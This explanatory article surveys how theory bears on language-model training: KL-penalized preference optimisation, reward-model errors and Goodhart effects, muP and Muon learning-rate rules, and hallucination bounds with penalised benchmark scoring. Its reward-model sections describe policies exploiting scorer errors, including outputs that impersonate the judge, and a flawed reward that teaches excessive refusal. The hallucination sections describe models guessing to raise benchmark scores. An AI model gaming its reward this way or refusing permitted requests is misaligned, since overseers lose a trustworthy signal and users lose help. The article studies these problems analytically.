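The paper's Theorem 2 gives the covariance above, but Definition 1, which is meant to turn the theorem into a computation, appears to swap the two rewards by putting r′ in the exponent and averaging r. The swap makes no difference when r and r′ are the same, as in Apple's experiments, but it would give wrong answers in the four-response example, so implementations of the estimator should follow Theorem 2.

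### Apple's comparison of training methods

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with the estimated limit on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia-1B and responding safely to harmful prompts with Zephyr-7B. They estimated the limit from 10,000 responses per query, although about 1,000 were enough over most of the KL range. For PPO, GRPO and DPO, they tried 13 to 18 hyperparameter combinations per task. The table shows the largest gain in reward within the KL range that the estimate covers.

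| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N stayed close to the limit at every KL value, while the three training methods were well below it. PPO's 0.214 comes from a noisy run that the team left out of its main chart. On the safety task, PPO had a larger area under its curve than GRPO across five random seeds, but GRPO had a higher peak, so their ranking depends on the measure.

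The close match at high KL is partly a result of the finite sample. When λ is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the single best response in the sample. With 10,000 responses, the estimated KL can't exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and Apple's safety curve ends at 9.14. Best-of-10,000 also picks the best of 10,000 responses, so the two would nearly coincide there even if the base model could, very rarely, produce much better responses. The comparison is more informative at lower KL, where the result is about what the bell-curve calculation predicts.

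Best-of-N also takes a lot of compute at inference. Approaching the limit at the largest distance from the base model took an N of almost 10,000, so the model has to write nearly 10,000 responses to every query and the reward model has to score them all. A service with a million queries a day would need about 10 billion responses a day. PPO and GRPO need their extra compute only once, during training.

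Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that PPO, GRPO and DPO have a structural limitation and that there is significant room for better algorithms. Their conclusion is right if the aim is to get the most reward for a given KL, but achieving that aim isn't the same as good alignment. The experiments measure reward with the same model that PPO and GRPO maximize and that best-of-N uses to choose responses. A method could therefore come closer to the limit by exploiting this model's errors more efficiently. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so some of its shortfall may come from learning slightly different preferences.

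In Gao and colleagues' experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, yet it reached a higher peak in true reward. They pointed out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises the KL without making the response better or worse, and they advised against using KL to compare different methods. Apple's experiments have no separate true reward, so they can't show whether best-of-N's extra reward made the responses better.

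### Errors in the reward model and ensembles

The exact solution also shows why small errors in a reward model can have large effects. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability by exp(1/λ), before normalization. This factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

Ordinary preference data can leave very large reward errors in place. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a dataset that compares helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 points to the reward of every refusal wouldn't change any predicted preference in this dataset, so the error wouldn't affect the training loss. The policy would still learn to refuse far too often. A developer can prevent this by collecting some comparisons between helpful answers and refusals.

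Another common remedy is an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models n grows, a policy trained on this average approaches the policy that infinitely many models would produce, and the difference in true reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, this limit is the best policy for the true reward. But if all the models favor long answers, so does their average, and adding more models doesn't remove that bias. This agrees with two earlier experimental papers they cite. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it, because the models share some of their mistakes.

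Developers can't use the theorem to decide how many reward models to train, because its worst-case constant is too large. The constant is exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both the true reward and a single model's error have a typical size of 0.5. Guaranteeing a difference of less than 1 point would then require about 750 reward models at λ = 0.5 and more than 10¹⁸ at λ = 0.1.

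### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Mroueh's bound fails if rewards have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

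Suppose the chance that a base-model response scores above x is 1/x³, so one response in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. Suppose also that a policy behaves like the base model except that, one time in 10,000, it writes one of these responses. Its average reward is higher by at least about 100, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁸), or about 0.003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, the same KL divergence would allow a gain of only about 0.08. If the enormous scores are errors, the policy is no better than the base model, and the KL penalty for the change is very small.

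Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, with a gain as large and a KL as small as one likes, but not that training would find them. They think reward and KL would more likely both grow, in which case true quality might still improve. Limiting the size of the reward rules out the problem. For example, *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for reasoning models that also drops the KL penalty, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. But where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, limiting the reward would teach an agent to ignore the largest gains and losses.

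Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but it was so improbable that training Llama to produce it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the base model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

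These results suggest that heavy tails weren't a problem for these two models, but don't rule them out. A sample of 16,000 responses with no enormous score is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 16,000, and in the example above, a rate of one in 10¹⁸ was enough. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite, which Kwa and colleagues think is most likely because errors in real reward models depend on response quality.

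One of their examples shows how this can happen. True quality follows a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy adds a random error with variance 4 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all other responses perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy looks unbiased. But the very highest scores go almost entirely to near-average responses with large positive errors, so a developer who selects only those gets average quality. A developer could check for this pattern by measuring whether a reward model's errors are larger for some kinds of response than for others.

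### Using the formulas to set a KL budget

A developer who accepts that the true reward peaks somewhere still has to decide how far to let the policy move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect this distance to the amount of preference data. In their model, rewards follow a bell curve, each prompt makes a random fraction p of all possible responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

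σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first quantity in the braces gives Mroueh's bound. The second arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and data about those responses can't help a policy choose among the others. Once the KL exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise the limit. The recommended KL budget therefore grows like ln(pM), so doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats to it.

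The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest true reward. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is good evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root, because ln M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues didn't test the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

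The formula is also hard to turn into a number because it depends on p, a simplification that nobody can measure directly. With 300,000 comparisons, the threshold is 13.3 nats if p = 1 but 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. A developer who already has a trusted judge can instead score several checkpoints from one run and keep the best.

There is little public evidence that developers use any of these formulas to choose their training settings. None of the fifteen choices taken from published recipes rests on one. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first measurements, but Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a penalty so small that it hardly mattered, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set theirs to zero in all but one set of experiments. Closed laboratories may use the formulas without saying so. The best-of-N formula has the clearest use, since it is the standard way for researchers to plot best-of-N on the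 same axis as trained policies.

Apple's estimator has been public for only a few months. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using it to choose between reward models before training, which may be its most practical use. A developer would score the same base-model responses with each candidate and with a more trusted judge, then use the covariance to predict which candidate leads to the highest true reward. For 500 queries with 1,000 responses each, this takes half a million responses and no training.

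But the estimate can only include errors that appear in the sample. For example, it could miss comments that impersonate the judge, like those Kenton and colleagues found. If a base model writes such a comment less than once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 per query will probably contain very few, and the candidate reward model will look safe. Reinforcement learning samples from the changing policy, so once it finds a trick like this, each update can make the trick more common.

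## Scaling rules for learning rates, a case where theory changed training

Theory has influenced pretraining more than alignment training. Developers of several large language models have set learning rates using rules derived from mathematical theory. Theory is easier to apply to pretraining because developers can directly measure the loss on new text, which they can't do with the true reward in alignment training.

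### The cost of finding a learning rate

A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make the loss grow without limit, which developers call divergence. Developers usually find a good value by trying several, which is expensive for a large model because each trial is a full training run. Tuning a small model and copying its settings to the large one often fails, because the best learning rate depends on the model's width, the number of units in each layer.

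In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues found that the best learning rate for simple image classifiers changed by about a factor of ten between a width of 256 and a width of 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest. When the team copied settings from a language model with 13 million parameters to BERT-large, which has 350 million, training diverged.

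### Two theories of very wide networks

Theorists often study neural networks as their width goes to infinity, because sums over many random weights become predictable. The limiting behavior depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) describes one such limit. The kernel K measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an ordinary network, K changes during training. In this limit it stays constant, so with a squared-error loss the errors e on the training examples follow a simple equation:

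de/dt = −Ke.

The errors split into independent components, each of which shrinks as exp(−κt), where κ is one of K's eigenvalues. A component with κ = 1 falls to 5% of its initial size by t = 3, while one with κ = 0.01 takes until t = 300. This proves that the training error goes to zero if every κ is positive, even though the problem isn't convex in the network's parameters. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) went further and proved that a fully trained, sufficiently wide network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a much older method, using this kernel.

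But the limit leaves out most of what pretraining does. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) explains that the activations inside such a network barely change during training. The network only learns to combine the random features it started with, whereas a language model has to learn useful features from text. The convergence proof therefore has the same weakness as the theorems on power-seeking and debate.

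Yang and Hu derived initial weights and learning rates from three conditions they wanted to hold as a network widens: the initial activations stay about the same size, the output stays bounded, and the features in every layer change by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes. These settings are called the maximal update parametrization, or muP.

### Deriving the rule

A hidden unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the inputs have a size of about 1. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum is about √n times the size of a weight. Weights with a size of about 1/√n therefore give a sum of about 1.

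The terms in an update don't cancel in the same way, because the gradient depends on the inputs. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the update lines up with the inputs, all n changes push the sum in the same direction, so it changes by about nη. To keep this change the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, one update changes the sum by about 0.26. At a width of 4,096, the same rate would change it by about 4.1, which is four times the size of the sum. The wider network has 16 times as many inputs per unit, so muP divides the hidden-layer learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to about 0.26.

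Under Adam, the rate for the input embeddings stays the same, because the number of terms feeding into them doesn't grow with width. A developer can't solve the problem by lowering one global rate, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide network would leave its embeddings almost untrained. muP also gives the output layer smaller initial weights and a lower rate, and rescales the attention scores.

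To use the rule, a developer needs only the ratio of the two widths. The constant, 0.001 in this example, comes from tuning the small model, and only the exponent comes from theory. This avoids the problem with the bounds on preference training, whose constants nobody could measure.

### The test on a 6.7-billion-parameter model

*Tensor Programs V* compares settings transferred with muP against other ways of choosing them. BLEU is a translation score for which higher is better.

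| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Result with muP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million parameters | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00 when tuning the large model with the same compute |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss 1.98 | 2.03 with published settings |

For GPT-3, the small model had a width of 256 and the large one 4,096, as in the worked example. The whole search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

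The paper reports two flaws in this comparison. The team accidentally gave the retrained baseline a different form of attention. They also trained the muP model at 32-bit precision, after numerical problems had made it diverge repeatedly, while the baseline used 16 bits. The result shows that settings from a tiny model can work on one 168 times larger, but not how much of the improvement came from muP. The translation test is cleaner. With the same compute, the team could try 64 combinations of settings on the small model or five on the large one, and the table gives medians over 25 repeated searches.

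Yang and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect transfer across width. They relied on experiments for depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, and warned that regularization settings such as weight decay would not transfer.

They also had no proof that the best learning rate would stop changing at a small enough width to be useful. The small model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, yet it must still perform worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle. Developers had already been using the rule for years when *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave the first proof of transfer across width, and only for linear networks. Under muP, the best learning rate for these networks approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows, while under the standard parametrization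 it approaches zero.

### Adoption and the role of weight decay

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models with published recipes have used variants of muP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. The evidence for other commercial models is weaker. Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a muP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote.

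Kosson and colleagues then showed that the usual explanation for muP's success is mostly wrong. The 1/n rule assumes that an update lines up with the inputs, but an update averages the gradients from every token in a batch. Each token's own contribution lines up with its input, while the other tokens' contributions point in more or less random directions. In a simplified model with independent tokens, the combined effect of the others is about √(B/n) times the token's own, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. With a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048, the ratio is about 23.

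The assumption holds briefly at the start of training because gradients from different tokens are similar then. In experiments on LLaMA models with up to 1 billion parameters, it soon failed. After that, updates had to be the same size relative to the weights at every width for a layer's features to change by the same amount. muP instead makes these relative updates smaller in wider networks.

Weight decay corrects this. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηw, where w is the weight-decay coefficient. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and the relative size of an update becomes proportional to √(ηw). If a developer divides η by 16 and leaves w alone, relative updates become four times smaller, and the best learning rate transfers poorly in longer runs. Multiplying w by 16 as well keeps relative updates the same size, and the rate transfers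 well.

In the version that works, weight decay therefore cancels muP's scaling for most of the run. The remaining effect is smaller updates at the beginning, much like the warmup developers already use, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Kosson and colleagues could often replace muP's scaling with an extra exponential warmup, although this took some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. They still consider muP with adjusted weight decay a practical choice. The theory produced a useful rule, though the rule works largely for a different reason than the one used to derive it.

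### A fitted formula and longer training runs

Developers can also skip the theory and fit a formula to small runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fit from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates. The best rate in this fit is proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the number of tokens lowers it by 22%.

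They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with settings transferred by muP from a 2-billion-parameter model. The fitted rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 42.2% for the muP version. But the transferred settings came from runs of about 200 billion tokens, so the team also needed a rule for training length. The comparison doesn't show whether the muP models did worse because of that rule or because of muP's rule for width.

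Zhou and colleagues also checked whether internal values grew with network width under standard settings, as muP was meant to prevent. They found no such growth until they removed QK-Norm, a now common component that normalizes the vectors used to compute attention scores. The attention scores then grew with width, as Yang and colleagues had reported. QK-Norm, an architectural change, had apparently solved much of the problem for which the theory prescribed separate learning rates. Tuning the learning rates of different parts of the network separately also gave no significant benefit.

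Other researchers have extended the rules instead of abandoning them. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) covers all the dimensions in its title and includes runs with 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens. It also warns that learning rates found at too small a scale are suboptimal. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines muP for mixture-of-experts models with a cube-root rule for training length, so one formula gives the learning rate for any width and number of steps. The public tests are still small by current standards. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites studies that tested muP at up to 10 billion parameters on pure Transformers, the standard language-model architecture.

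### How much of Muon came from theory

Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used for most of V4's parameters, has a more mixed origin. Adam treats each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix G, which factors as USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the gradient's strength along each one. Muon discards S and updates the weights with UVᵀ. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves 100 times farther in one direction than in the other, but Muon moves equally far in both.

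The theoretical justification for using UVᵀ is that it decreases the loss the most among all updates with the same spectral norm, as long as the step is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, so limiting it also limits how much the update can change a layer's output, which is close to what muP is designed to control.

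*From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces the use of the spectral norm in neural-network training back to 2015. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who are among Muon's authors, later interpreted several optimizers in these terms. Their paper *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2025) states that Muon uses their methods. Much of the rest of Muon's design came from experiments, including the choices to average the gradients before discarding S and to train the output layer with AdamW. Computing U and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. The strengths it produces can be off by as much as 30% without harming training.

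Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, report that the Muon optimizer learns over 30% more than AdamW from the same data and adds less than 3% to training time. Muon became known by setting speed records for training small models, where competitors had good reason to tune AdamW well. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot then added weight decay, adjusted the size of the updates, and trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) puts the efficiency gain in Moonshot's work at about a factor of two. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports more cautiously that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and that it kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article on speeding up Muon, developers have also used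 the optimizer for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

Adam became widely used even though its convergence proof was faulty, and Muon began to spread before it had a proof. Li and Hong (2025) analyzed Muon in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon* after it had succeeded in training large models. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius*, the approximate version that developers use had no guarantees until 2026. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) still describes the theory behind Muon as largely obscure. The geometric explanation may also be wrong, because on GPT-2 an optimizer that replaces the strengths in S with random noise performs as well as Muon.

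The theory doesn't settle Muon's learning rate either. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026), the best rate drifted as models grew from 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters, even under muP. PyTorch offers three ways to scale Muon's updates. Bernstein's rule, which comes from the theory, multiplies the update by √(A/B) for a matrix with A rows and B columns. Jordan's original rule, the default, is the same except that the factor never falls below 1, so a matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns gets a factor of 1 instead of 0.5. Moonshot's rule matches the typical size of AdamW's updates, so developers can reuse learning rates they tuned for AdamW.

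### A convex bound that matches learning-rate schedules

Developers also have to decide how the learning rate should change during a run. A cosine schedule lowers it along a cosine curve. A newer schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and then reduces it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly. Developers found both schedules mainly by experiment.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared real loss curves with a 2023 bound from convex optimization. The bound assumes a convex loss surface and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but language models have non-convex loss surfaces and the experiments used AdamW. The curves still had almost the same shape as the bound, including the sudden drop in loss.

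The bound on the final loss, measured from the lowest possible loss, has the form

aD²/γ + bγG².

Here γ is the peak learning rate, D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and G is a limit on the size of the gradients. a and b depend only on the schedule and the number of steps, T. The peak rate that minimizes the bound is (D/G)√(a/b), and the bound is then a multiple of DG/√T. For 50,000 steps, the multiple is 3.5 with a constant rate, 2.2 with a cooldown over the last fifth of the run, and 2.0 with a linear decay from the start.

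Nobody knows D or G for a language model, so the bound can't predict the loss or even the best learning rate. But D/G cancels in the ratio between the best rates of two schedules. The theory predicts that a straight-line decay should start at about twice the best rate for a run with a 20% cooldown. In a sweep on a 124-million-parameter model, Schaipp and colleagues found almost exactly this ratio. The straight-line decay also reached a slightly lower loss, 2.954 compared with 2.966.

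They also used the bound to extend finished runs. If a developer has tuned the rate for 50,000 steps and then extends the run to 100,000, the bound implies multiplying the rate by 0.525 for the additional steps. For an extension to 200,000, the factor is 0.375. In tests on models with 124 and 210 million parameters, this lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the rate unchanged. The improvement is small, but matching it through longer training alone would take about 6–7% more steps.

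Schaipp and colleagues admit they can't explain why a convex theory fits so well. A more common type of bound, which covers the best point reached during training instead of the last one, doesn't resemble real loss curves. The bound for the last point shows the sudden drop clearly only if gradients don't shrink toward zero.

The prediction for longer runs may not carry over to larger models. According to the bound, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, so training four times as long should halve it. The formula Zhou and colleagues fitted to mixture-of-experts models lowers the rate by only 39%, and a cube-root rule lowers it by 37%. If those figures are right, a developer relying on the bound would set the rate about a fifth too low.

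## Impossibility results and what developers did with them

Scaling rules changed training because they gave developers a number to set. Impossibility theorems don't, but they can still change training if developers find an assumption they can drop. This has partly happened with hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce.

### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects such a fact to others, so a model that hasn't seen it in training can't work it out. The paper assumes ideal conditions: the training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, and the model writes without a prompt.

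Their proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 sampled statements report facts that appear only once in the sample, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will report new facts. A model that predicts the source well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to facts it hasn't seen. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so most of what it writes there is false. With a probability of at least 99%,

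hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have, on average, that frequency in real text. This version of the bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about someone's lunch report a fact that appears nowhere else. If so, their theorem implies that a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunch reports. People usually mention articles and books in several places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models often invent references.

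Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The 2023 formula can't show this, because there are only 364 wrong birthdays for each right one, and 300/364 is already 0.82. Their new bound also covers prompts and models that can answer "I don't know". For birthdays it is

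error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million. For 100,000 it is negative, and so vacuous. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about s, so nobody can improve the bound by much.

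This result follows from a more general one, which turns the language model into a classifier. Half of the statements to classify are true ones from the training distribution, and half are random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements.

1. Each false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.
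2. The classifier also wrongly rejects true statements below the threshold. Twice their share of the mixture is the share of real text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model writes below-threshold statements equally often, and at most V/E of its probability there can go to true ones. The rest are errors.
3. Together, these give: error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ.

δ is the difference between how often the model's text and real text fall above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A developer can estimate δ from samples, unlike the unknown constants in theorems about preference training. Counting how often a fact appears is harder, since real text can express the same fact in many ways.

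In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, 312 in all, could halve hallucinations while making the model less calibrated. The theorem directly suggests this training method, but it conflicts with the common practice of removing duplicates from pretraining data, and the simulations don't show that it would help a production model.

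The theory also defines facts narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is anything the source of the documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

### The assumption that developers can drop

Neither paper concludes that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated as a model of text. Developers can give up calibration too, because users want an assistant to give correct answers rather than faithfully sample the web. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward.

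Public accounts sometimes leave out the distinction between base models and post-trained models. In *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a Georgia Tech article from November 2026, Santosh Vempala calls hallucinations "inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says they are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The theorem supports Vempala's claim for calibrated base models and doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about post-trained models.

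Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing after post-training to the way developers test them. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who selects models by such scores will favor those that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

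*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a confidence target t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is then p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Answering gains 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%. The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for this target, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The published version uses 3.

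Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the SAT, a US university entrance test, once did it. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust its answers. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives scores without and with this method.

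| Model | Usual question, no penalty | Usual question, penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1 stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the first column, a method that prevents errors makes every model look worse. In the second, a penalty reverses this, even when it isn't stated in the question. Stating the penalty mainly helps models that don't use the method, because they then abstain more often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

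Kalai and colleagues also report that the method improves scores when the question includes an instruction to guess. But for that case they changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which makes the result weaker evidence that a single technique does well under every rubric.

None of these calculations uses the lower bound on hallucination, which explains why a base model makes up facts. The case for penalties needs only a comparison of expected scores, and this simpler argument gives developers something to change.

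### Changes to benchmarks by late 2026

In November 2025, two months after the preprint, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of factual questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a confidence target of 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the launch that grading without penalties encourages models and the laboratories training them to attempt every question. The preprint contains the same argument, though the timing doesn't prove that it led to the benchmark.

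The benchmark now counts toward a widely followed ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model got wrong or declined. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and declines the rest. Answering one more question then raises its expected index score only if its confidence is above about 56%. If the model knows 80% of the answers, the threshold is about 71%, because fewer questions remain and each error raises the hallucination rate more.

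The other eight tests make up 85% of the index, and several, including the question set HLE-Diamond, still count only correct answers. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark outside the index that gives zero credit for any task with a serious hallucination. But work that leaves out a required item also fails, so the benchmark doesn't reward a model for admitting a gap.

Scores have improved a great deal. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a highest accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, from different models. By December, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed 79% and 4%, again from different models, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

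Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score in December, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. This is compatible with good judgment, because under that penalty answering at 51% confidence still raises the expected score. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 43. The choice of penalty affects which model looks best, and the theory doesn't determine it, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on how the model is used.

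Anthropic has also adopted net scores in its reports. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, describes correct minus incorrect answers as the key measure of factual hallucination. Adopting the measure doesn't guarantee progress on it. In a later Anthropic report, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score.

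OpenAI's shift toward abstention began before the preprint. When Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions and answered 20.8% wrongly. The older o4-mini declined only 2.6% and answered 76.8% wrongly, yet it was more accurate, at 20.6% to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%.

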